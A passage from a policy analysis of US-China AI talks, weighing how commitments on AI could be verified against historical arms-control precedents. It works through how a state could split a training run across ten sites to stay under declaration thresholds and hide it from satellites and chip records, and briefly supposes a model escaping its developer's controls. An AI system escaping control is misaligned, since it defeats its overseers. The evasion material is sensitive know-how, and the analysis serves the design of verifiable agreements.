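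So far the results are closer to the MacCarthy and Schonander plan. The September texts provide for an exchange of views, Bessent spoke of best practices, and chip controls stayed outside the dialogue. The incident channel is the exception, because MacCarthy and Schonander would accept at most a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. A channel that carried useful warnings would need an agreed definition of an incident, which the two governments would have to negotiate.

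### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. According to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), American planners have treated the summit largely as a setting for that meeting since the summer. Chips, minerals and the trade truce will take up some of the time the presidents could spend on AI.

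In its readout from Shenzhen, China promised an action plan for the whole relationship and more cooperation on AI, and Trump has promised guardrails. The presidents could announce either in Miami, but neither government has said what the plan or the guardrails would contain. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test is whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements that no longer need a president to settle every dispute. On AI, a published list of reportable incidents, with a named office in each government and a deadline for the first reply, would meet that test better than another statement about human control.

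## Whether a commitment on AI could be checked

Even if the United States and China agreed on a precise rule about AI, each might be unable to tell whether the other was keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such problems explain why rivals seldom limit their weapons. A government could overcome its rival's distrust by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but governments refuse because the inspectors would also learn where to attack and what to steal.

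### The trade-off between openness and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build weapons and another tries to catch it. Two quantities decide whether they can agree:

- *N* is the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating. It rises if a secret programme could succeed quickly or would bring a large advantage.
- *S* is the highest chance of detection that the inspected state can safely allow. Beyond it, the other side learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement.

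If spies and satellites already provide *N*, the two states need no inspectors, as with the satellites that checked SALT I. Otherwise they need inspections, and an agreement is possible only if

*N* ≤ *S*

For example, if deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection but anything above 40 percent would expose the inspected state to attack, no set of inspections will satisfy both sides. But if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

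Iraq in the 1990s shows how the condition can fail. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

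The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can make compliance checkable without exposing other weapons secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single factory, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

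### Why technologies differ

Some technologies make this trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an outsider can tell the military use of 24 military technologies from their civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. A technology with many uses is risky to inspect because inspectors see much more than the item they came to check.

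| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place five cases in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Only one of them, biological weapons, produced an agreement, and that agreement has no verification system. They expect military AI to belong in the dead zone too, because an outsider would have to examine the software itself to learn what it is for.

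This is a useful warning, but it rests on only five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. Vaynman and Volpe also treat AI as a single technology. How well the other side can check a commitment depends on whether it covers trained models, which fit on a few disks, or the data centres that produce them, which are large buildings with their own cooling plants.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

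The Lima statement on human control concerns software that other governments cannot see. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

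Even a reliable test would need access to the nuclear command system. An inspector who learned how warnings reach a president would also learn how to fake or delay them, so *S* is probably close to zero.

The remaining way to check a commitment is through public information, but China publishes much less about its forces than the United States does. Fujimoto and Benz note that an American military strategy for using AI to analyse battlefield information also provides for a link to nuclear command and control. China can learn this from American documents.

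But *N* may also be low. A leader has little to gain from secretly letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, unless an attack might leave no time to respond.

### Notice of AI incidents

A government can often check an incident report it receives from another government. If Washington reported that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network, Chinese technicians could compare the report with their own records, but they could not tell how many other incidents Washington had not reported.

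Satellites would detect a missile launch that a government had failed to announce, but a failure to report an intrusion involving AI would be discovered only if the victim found the intrusion and traced it to its source. If a dangerous model escaped its developer's controls but harmed nobody abroad, the other government might never learn of it.

A duty to report every serious incident is hard to check. To look for unreported incidents, the other side would need access to company records or to employees willing to talk, and those records could reveal unpatched software flaws that an intelligence agency would want. A duty to report incidents that reach the other country's systems is partly checkable.

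### Shared testing before release

The two governments could agree that developers must test advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. How well each side could check the other's compliance would depend on how companies release their models. Most Chinese models are open, so outsiders can repeat the tests, but most leading American models are closed, and outsiders can only send them questions through the company's service, which may block dangerous questions.

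Repeating a test shows what a model can do, but not whether the developer tested it before release. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model at the time of the test and later show that the released version matches it. This would not prove that the test was any good, or that the developer acted on the result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into similar steps. Inspectors must confirm which model the developer tested, that the reported result is true, and that the developer has no undeclared models.

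Joint testing would help with the first two steps but reveal more. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether an AI model can help make biological or nuclear weapons can expose sensitive information, because a good set of questions reveals what its writers know about making such weapons. They think shared testing procedures and joint research on verification are safer subjects for rivals. Washington and Beijing could agree on how to run a test while each kept its own questions secret.

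### A training run split over ten sites

A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Suppose that an agreement requires governments to declare every run of 10^26 operations or more. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. With 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

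10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the agreement counts operations by site, the developer can put 10,000 chips at each of ten sites. Each site then performs 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, in the same 29 days, and nobody has to declare anything. In practice the run would take somewhat longer, because the sites would have to exchange results. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state evading a ban on large runs might well spread the work out like this.

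Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a developer that had to keep each site below 10^25 operations could use twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. The agreement could instead count operations per training run, but inspectors would then have to show that separate sites were working on the same model.

Satellites would help only a little. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that they reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The ten sites in the example are right at this limit, and the twenty smaller ones would fall below it. Several hundred data centres worldwide also use more than 10 megawatts, and a photograph does not show what any of them is computing.

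Other measures would show more, at a price:

| Measure | What it would add | What it would reveal | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The total for the run, if the developer is honest | The timing and size of a new model | Declare ten separate small runs |
| Records of chip ownership and location | One developer holds 100,000 chips at ten sites | The country's computing capacity | Use chips missing from the records |
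| Logs of chip use | The ten sites together performed 10^26 operations | How busy each site is and how often it fails | Say the chips were answering customers' questions |
| Monitoring of network traffic | The sites regularly exchanged large amounts of data | How the developer organises training | Disguise the traffic |
| Inspectors who repeat part of the declared work | Whether the declaration matches the computation | The model, data and code, unless the equipment keeps them sealed | Do the forbidden work elsewhere |

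Chip records look the most promising because few companies make advanced chips, but many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and that its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. They estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for ten simultaneous runs like the one in the example.

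*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter solution. Under its draft treaty, inspectors would continuously check how declared sites use their chips. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

That draft also prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could complete in 29 days. A site of that size uses about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds are lowered. They cannot rule out that a state could hide even a site with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

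Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about declared sites. They describe six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic and sensors that measure power use. These could probably be evaded until engineers have built and tested better versions. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could begin these fairly soon, though a Chinese engineer would take a grave risk by reporting a violation. In 2026, each government could probably recognise the largest data centres on the other's territory, but neither could be confident that the other was staying below a limit.

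### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that solving one of these problems can worsen another. He considers an agreement under which Washington and Beijing would declare large training runs in advance to avoid surprise, but would not limit them.

Suppose Chinese sites sent only brief reports confirming that they had followed the rule. American analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, power data and job advertisements, and use AI to work out when a laboratory was preparing a new model. Beijing would expect this and send less. Washington would be less sure of Chinese compliance and ask for more access, which would make Beijing more afraid of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes a violation easier to detect but can also lower *S*, because each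 piece of data reveals more.

Politicians can speed up this cycle. In the test-ban talks, both sides chose their number of inspections for political reasons, and opponents of a ban emphasized that an explosion could be muffled in a cavity, though this would have been hard to do. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to emphasize every imaginable evasion in the same way.

The INF factory sensor suggests that governments can sometimes escape the cycle, because it revealed only the one fact that mattered. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, with technical limits on what inspectors can collect and a record that lets the inspected side check what the inspectors kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile intelligence service.

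A missile stays the same after it leaves the factory, but the capability that developers can get from a given amount of computing changes. As training becomes more efficient, a run below a computing threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question.

### Talking without signing

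Some sceptics see these difficulties as a reason to avoid any formal agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, hotlines and voluntary norms but advises the United States not to sign anything. The American think tank fears that dialogue will gradually lead to limits that only one side observes. It cites two precedents, one in which a state left a treaty openly and one in which a state cheated in secret.

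The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. R Street argues that Japan's withdrawal in 1934 left the other navies organised around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But the treaty required two years' notice, so the other powers had time to react. Compliance was also easier to check than R Street's comparison with AI implies. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or guns, and find that the treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade. Downs and colleagues point out that Japan cheated in secret, but spies would almost certainly have noticed an extra battleship.

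In one respect, the naval precedent is more worrying for AI than R Street suggests. A battleship took years to build, but a country that already had 100,000 chips could finish the training run in the example a month after leaving an agreement. Requiring notice before withdrawal would help only if the country respected the notice period.

The second precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is stronger. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons. The convention's members have never agreed on an inspection system, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

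Still, the convention did not force the United States to give up its weapons, because President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969. The main harm was that other governments could not see the Soviet programme and may have felt safer than they were. People often misunderstand the effects of violations, according to a War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements.

The two precedents are good reasons not to sign a limit on AI that nobody can check, particularly if secret cheating would bring a large advantage. They do not rule out every agreement. The Washington-Moscow hotline, which R Street praises, and the launch notices of 1988 both rest on signed agreements that do not limit any weapon.

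In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than R Street. They say that China would cheat on any agreement, and that inspectors could learn little from a model that can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips instead.

Dodge and Hochberg are right about the model, but their own policy depends on tracking chips. If American officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could use similar records to check an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg's examples suggest that smuggling and rented computing sometimes make such records inadequate, but that would weaken export controls too.

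### Rules that need little checking

Some rules avoid most of these problems because a breach is obvious or brings little gain. For example, if the two sides set a deadline for acknowledging incident messages, the sender would soon know whether the other had complied, and neither would have to open a laboratory or data centre to inspectors. Ignoring a message would also bring little military advantage, though a government might still do it to show displeasure.

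Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone. Governments could restrict what others do with AI instead of what they possess. A rule against using AI agents to attack hospitals, for example, would require no inspection of the agents, because the hospitals would notice an attack. But as with earlier cyberattacks, the victim might not be able to prove who was responsible, and could respond only after the damage was done.

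That delay may be acceptable for many incidents, but it is a serious weakness for dangerous models. Once a developer has trained one, others can copy it within hours, and a government that learns of the training run afterwards can no longer prevent it. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to give warning.

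## What the channels that produced norms had in common

Rivals may break a rule even when each can see what the other is doing. After 2014, American crews could see whether Chinese pilots were following the agreed rules for encounters in the air, but the number of risky intercepts still rose sharply from 2021.

The table covers twenty cases, including the US-China AI channel. A "cost for refusing" is any harm a government expects from staying out of an arrangement or breaking it, such as sanctions or dangerous treatment of its own ships. The last column lists the questions on which each case did well: 1 (specific conduct), 2 (a duty with a deadline), 3 (a change in conduct) and 4 (survival when relations broke down).

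| Case | Narrow, observable conduct | Danger both had felt | Specialists on both sides | Scheduled meetings | Leaders' backing | Cost for refusing | Four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban experts, 1958 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Report only |
| Surprise attack talks, 1958 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, for upkeep | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | 4; partly 1, 2, 3 |
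| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1, 4; partly 3 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, 4; partly 2, 3 |
| US-Soviet naval agreement, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, 2, 4; probably 3 |
| Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, 1973 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Arms export talks, 1977–78 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No agreement |
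| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No agreement |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Constant contact | Yes | Yes | 1, 2, 4; partly 3 |
| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly 2, 4 |
| US-Russia cyber line, 2013 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | 4 |
| US-China encounter rules, 2014 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly 1 |
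| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly 1 |
| US-China trade secrets accord, 2015 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | For China | Partly 1, 2, 3 |
| US-Russia ransomware talks, 2021–22 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | 3 |
| Five-power nuclear statement, 2022 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| US-China nuclear consultation, 2023 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | None |
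| Lima statement, 2024 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly 1 |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | No | Partly | Unclear | One session | Yes | No | None yet |

Many of these entries are judgements, and someone else could fill in several of them differently. Knowing how each case ended also makes it easy to see more order than there was. Still, five arrangements became working norms at least in part: the hotline, the partial test ban, the ABM Treaty, the naval agreement of 1972 and the launch notices. All five included Washington and Moscow but not Beijing.

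### Three close pairs

The United States and the Soviet Union met at two Geneva conferences within six months in 1958. At the first, scientists agreed on how to detect nuclear tests. At the second, on surprise attack, the delegates never agreed on an agenda. A lack of fear cannot explain that failure, since both countries had suffered a surprise attack in 1941. The scientists had a narrower question, and the Soviet government wanted a result from their talks, so these two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered.

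Moscow still wanted a ban over the next five years, but the negotiators reached a treaty only after they narrowed the subject by leaving out underground tests. This suggests that the narrower subject mattered, not just Moscow's wish for a ban.

Naval officers ran the American maritime agreements with both the Soviet Union and China, and both agreements provided for a yearly meeting. The Chinese agreement did little for conduct at sea, so yearly meetings alone cannot explain why the Soviet one worked. The Soviet agreement also had detailed rules for captains, and by 1972 each navy had ships that the other could harass.

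The 2014 encounter rules offer a rough test of whether detailed rules work when only one side needs protecting. They covered both Chinese and American crews, but off China it is mostly Chinese fighters that intercept American planes. Beijing therefore gives up a useful tool by following the rules and gets little protection in return. Their failure suggests that detailed rules are not enough in such a case. They may also have failed partly because they were looser than those agreed with the Soviets, since they let pilots put their mission first.

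The 2015 trade secrets accord and the 2021 ransomware talks both grew out of summits, and in both cases Washington wanted a rival to stop hacking that hurt American companies. The accord had a published text and was backed by ministerial meetings and a threat of sanctions. The ransomware group had no published text and worked from information about particular suspects. Yet it was easier to link Russia's arrests to the talks than to link the fall in Chinese hacking to the accord, because the hacking had begun to fall a year before the accord.

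Russia gave up less than China, because it arrested criminals while China had to restrain its own officers. It was also easier for the United States to check whether Russia had acted on a request about named people than whether China had obeyed a ban that depended on a hacker's intent. Neither arrangement survived a breakdown in relations.

### Which conditions look necessary

All five working norms at least partly met two conditions: each side could observe the other's conduct, and each stood to lose something if the rule collapsed. None of the failures clearly met both. A navy that staged mock attacks would face them in return, and a government that withheld launch notices would risk having its next test mistaken for an attack. Under the trade secrets accord, only China stood to lose something.

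A channel seems to need leaders' backing at the start, but that is far from sufficient, because seven earlier arrangements had it and still fell short. Backing also seems to matter less once officials have a routine, since they kept exchanging launch notices under presidents with little interest in better relations.

The other three conditions are probably helpful but not necessary. The hotline and the test ban succeeded without scheduled meetings. Meetings are most useful once a rule exists, as when the American and Soviet navies used theirs to settle complaints about violations. A recent scare hastened the hotline, but no crisis came shortly before the ABM Treaty or the launch notices. Specialists took part in all five successes and in many failures. Governments tend to send specialists when they have already chosen a narrow subject, so it is hard to say how much the specialists contributed.

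Some cases do not fit this pattern. The encounter rules of 2014 at least partly met every condition but one and still failed. The ransomware talks changed conduct without any public rule. From late 1958, the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years without an agreement, which suggests that governments can do without a rule for a while when they want the same thing.

The evidence cannot support firmer conclusions. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never occurred in the twenty cases. The conditions also tend to occur together. All five successes were American-Soviet, so the real cause could be something particular to that relationship, such as roughly equal forces.

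Secrecy is a further problem, because governments keep much of the compliance data confidential and some violations may never have come to light.

### Simple rules and the fear of reprisal

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares a much longer list of cases, from the medieval Church's ban on crossbows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It concludes that limits succeed when governments want them and they are feasible. Whether governments want a limit depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible or destabilising they find it. Feasibility requires a clear line, an ability to comply in battle, some way to see whether others comply, and a small enough number of countries whose agreement matters.

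By one account, fear of reprisal restrains governments more than law does. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. Cyberattacks on power grids fit the same pattern.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans last better than rules about when a weapon is allowed. They judge that a 1980 protocol regulating land mines failed and that the 1997 treaty banning them has mostly succeeded. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 treaty, so its success is weak evidence of what great powers will accept. Scharre and Lamberth make an exception for American-Soviet treaties, whose complicated rules could work because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. This exception is more relevant here because a US-China channel would have both advantages.

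They conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on success. Their list includes six informal or tacit arrangements, none of which they class as a failure, and five binding rules that they class as outright failures. This comparison makes informal restraint look more successful than it is, because historians can find a failed treaty from its surviving text but have no such record of a tacit understanding that never took hold.

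Scharre and Lamberth are generous elsewhere in what they count as a success. They include SALT II, although it let both arsenals grow, and American-Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons, although the Soviet Union tested an interceptor several times in the 1970s and again in 1980. A stricter standard would shorten their list of successes but wouldn't change the point about reprisal.

For AI, they suggest, among other things, regulating behaviour that others can see, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, regardless of the software inside. The 1972 naval agreement took a similar approach. But they doubt that a rival could observe limits on AI in nuclear command, which is the difficulty with the Lima statement.

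### How ideas and safety technology reach a rival

A government will not accept a rule against a danger its officials do not believe in. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how belief in such a danger spread before the ABM Treaty. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy goal. The experts in this case were Americans from several factions that disagreed about much else.

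One of them was Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a government study on protecting Americans in a nuclear war. The study convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent enormous losses. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, where scientists could present such conclusions directly to the White House. If defence was hopeless, each side's safety depended on the other's fear of retaliation, and a missile defence system could upset that balance. According to Adler, the US government based its negotiations on these ideas, which spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

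The timing fits Adler's account. Kosygin defended missile defences as moral in 1967, and his government agreed to limit them five years later. But the Soviet arsenal was also catching up with the American one in those years, and a country with more to gain from a limit may be readier to accept arguments for it. Adler presents his account as a challenge to theories that explain such changes by the balance of power. The ABM case alone cannot rule those theories out, because both the ideas and the balance changed before 1972.

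Experts in the United States and China may be starting to share beliefs about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to tests that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's findings. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that both sides now take such risks seriously, whereas only one used to. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes were, which could distort their advice or make officials distrust it.

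Rivals can exchange an idea more easily than a working technology. In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including efforts that failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports his finding that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Sharing a complex system requires close technical cooperation, which can expose sensitive information. The same trade-off makes inspections difficult.

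RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the precedent of permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks because a safer rival made Americans safer too. RAND suggests that the same reasoning could apply to China and AI, and thinks that earlier contact between experts helps.

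Ding's distinction also fits two projects the United States undertook with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Exchanging short launch notices takes little trust. The joint early-warning centre planned in 2000 would have needed much more, and it never opened, though other disputes also stood in the way. In AI, two governments could describe to each other how they test a model long before they could test one together.

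### McGuire's case for a wider lead

McGuire doubts that a narrow agenda and good experts will be enough with China. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. It would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have called a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. And no Chinese leader has had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis.

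He therefore expects Beijing to accept real limits in only two situations. One is a disaster frightening enough to change its priorities. The other is an American lead so large, and still growing, that China would gain from restraining American AI even if it had to accept limits on its own. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated the lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then comply because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to detect cheating.

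The American-Soviet record mostly supports the opposite conclusion. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its Baruch Plan proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Fujimoto and Benz similarly say the main treaties came after most of the American advantage had disappeared.

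Two cases give McGuire some support. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States while its economy was failing. In 2015, when US sanctions were ready, Beijing promised to stop commercial hacking. But the Chinese strategists he cites think that Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet decline, so Beijing would probably treat the INF Treaty as a warning. And the 2015 threat worked because China could avoid the sanctions by agreeing, whereas McGuire would tighten export controls whether or not Beijing agreed to limits.

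Another weakness of his plan is that the leading country must accept limits too, and a United States two years ahead would have little reason to do so. In the anti-satellite talks of the 1970s, the Soviet Union had a working weapon and would not trade it for an American one that did not yet exist. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model of technology races, finds that when the rewards for leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within certain bounds. In the bargain it examines, which is close to the opposite of maximum pressure, the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

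Waiting for a shock is no more reliable. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but the encounter rules took thirteen years after the EP-3 collision and then failed to restrain pilots. The scare over a Norwegian rocket in 1995 led to a plan that nobody carried out. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped start talks but has not yet produced a rule.

Many people in Beijing would argue that a weaker party has good reason to refuse rules that would keep it weaker. This objection is strong against limits on capability. For example, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wanted the September 2026 talks to discuss slowing AI development, and Beijing could fairly ask whether that would preserve the American lead. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the American or British one in 1922 and later abandoned the limits. Most countries did accept permanent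 inferiority under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in return for a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm, but few of them were competing to be a superpower.

The objection is much weaker against rules of conduct. The Soviet navy was still behind the American one in 1972, but a ban on mock attacks did not keep it behind. A deadline for answering a message about an AI incident would likewise leave China free to catch up. On the American side, the R Street Institute fears one-sided limits, but that objection is just as weak against such a deadline.

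### How often symbolic statements harden

Officials often defend a vague statement as a first step. Seven earlier statements and reports show how often a second step followed.

| Text | Working norm that followed | Time taken or elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' report on test detection, 1958 | Partial test ban, without the experts' network | 5 years |
| Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, 1973 | None | 53 years |
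| Geneva summit statement, 1985 | Launch notices | 30 months |
| UN finding that law applies in cyberspace, 2013 | None, though eleven voluntary norms came in 2015 | 13 years |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | None, though talks on an instrument will follow | 7 years |
| Five-power nuclear statement, 2022 | None | Almost 5 years |
| Lima statement, 2024 | None | 2 years |

Two out of seven is a low rate, though the recent texts may still produce norms. In both successes, officials had practical work to do. The 1985 statement's instruction to study risk reduction centres led to an agreement in 22 months, and the centres then carried the launch notices, while its sentence about nuclear war has not become a rule in 41 years. There was no such instruction at Lima. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the principle, not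 whether to follow it.

Some rules take much longer. McNamara counts about 25 years from the first nuclear weapons to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth list seventeen years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control. These meetings often ended without agreement or produced treaties that collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth also find that successful rules tend to build on earlier ones. But support can also shrink, as it did for the REAIM texts on military AI between 2024 and 2026.

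The texts of September 2026 give officials the task of setting up an incident channel. At the pace of the 1980s, the United States and China would agree on the channel's working arrangements around July 2028 and on a specific duty to use it around March 2029. That pace may be optimistic, because the talks of the 1980s involved Gorbachev, who wanted agreements. It may also be too slow, because missile tests changed little between 1985 and 1988, while AI developers will have replaced today's models several times by 2029.
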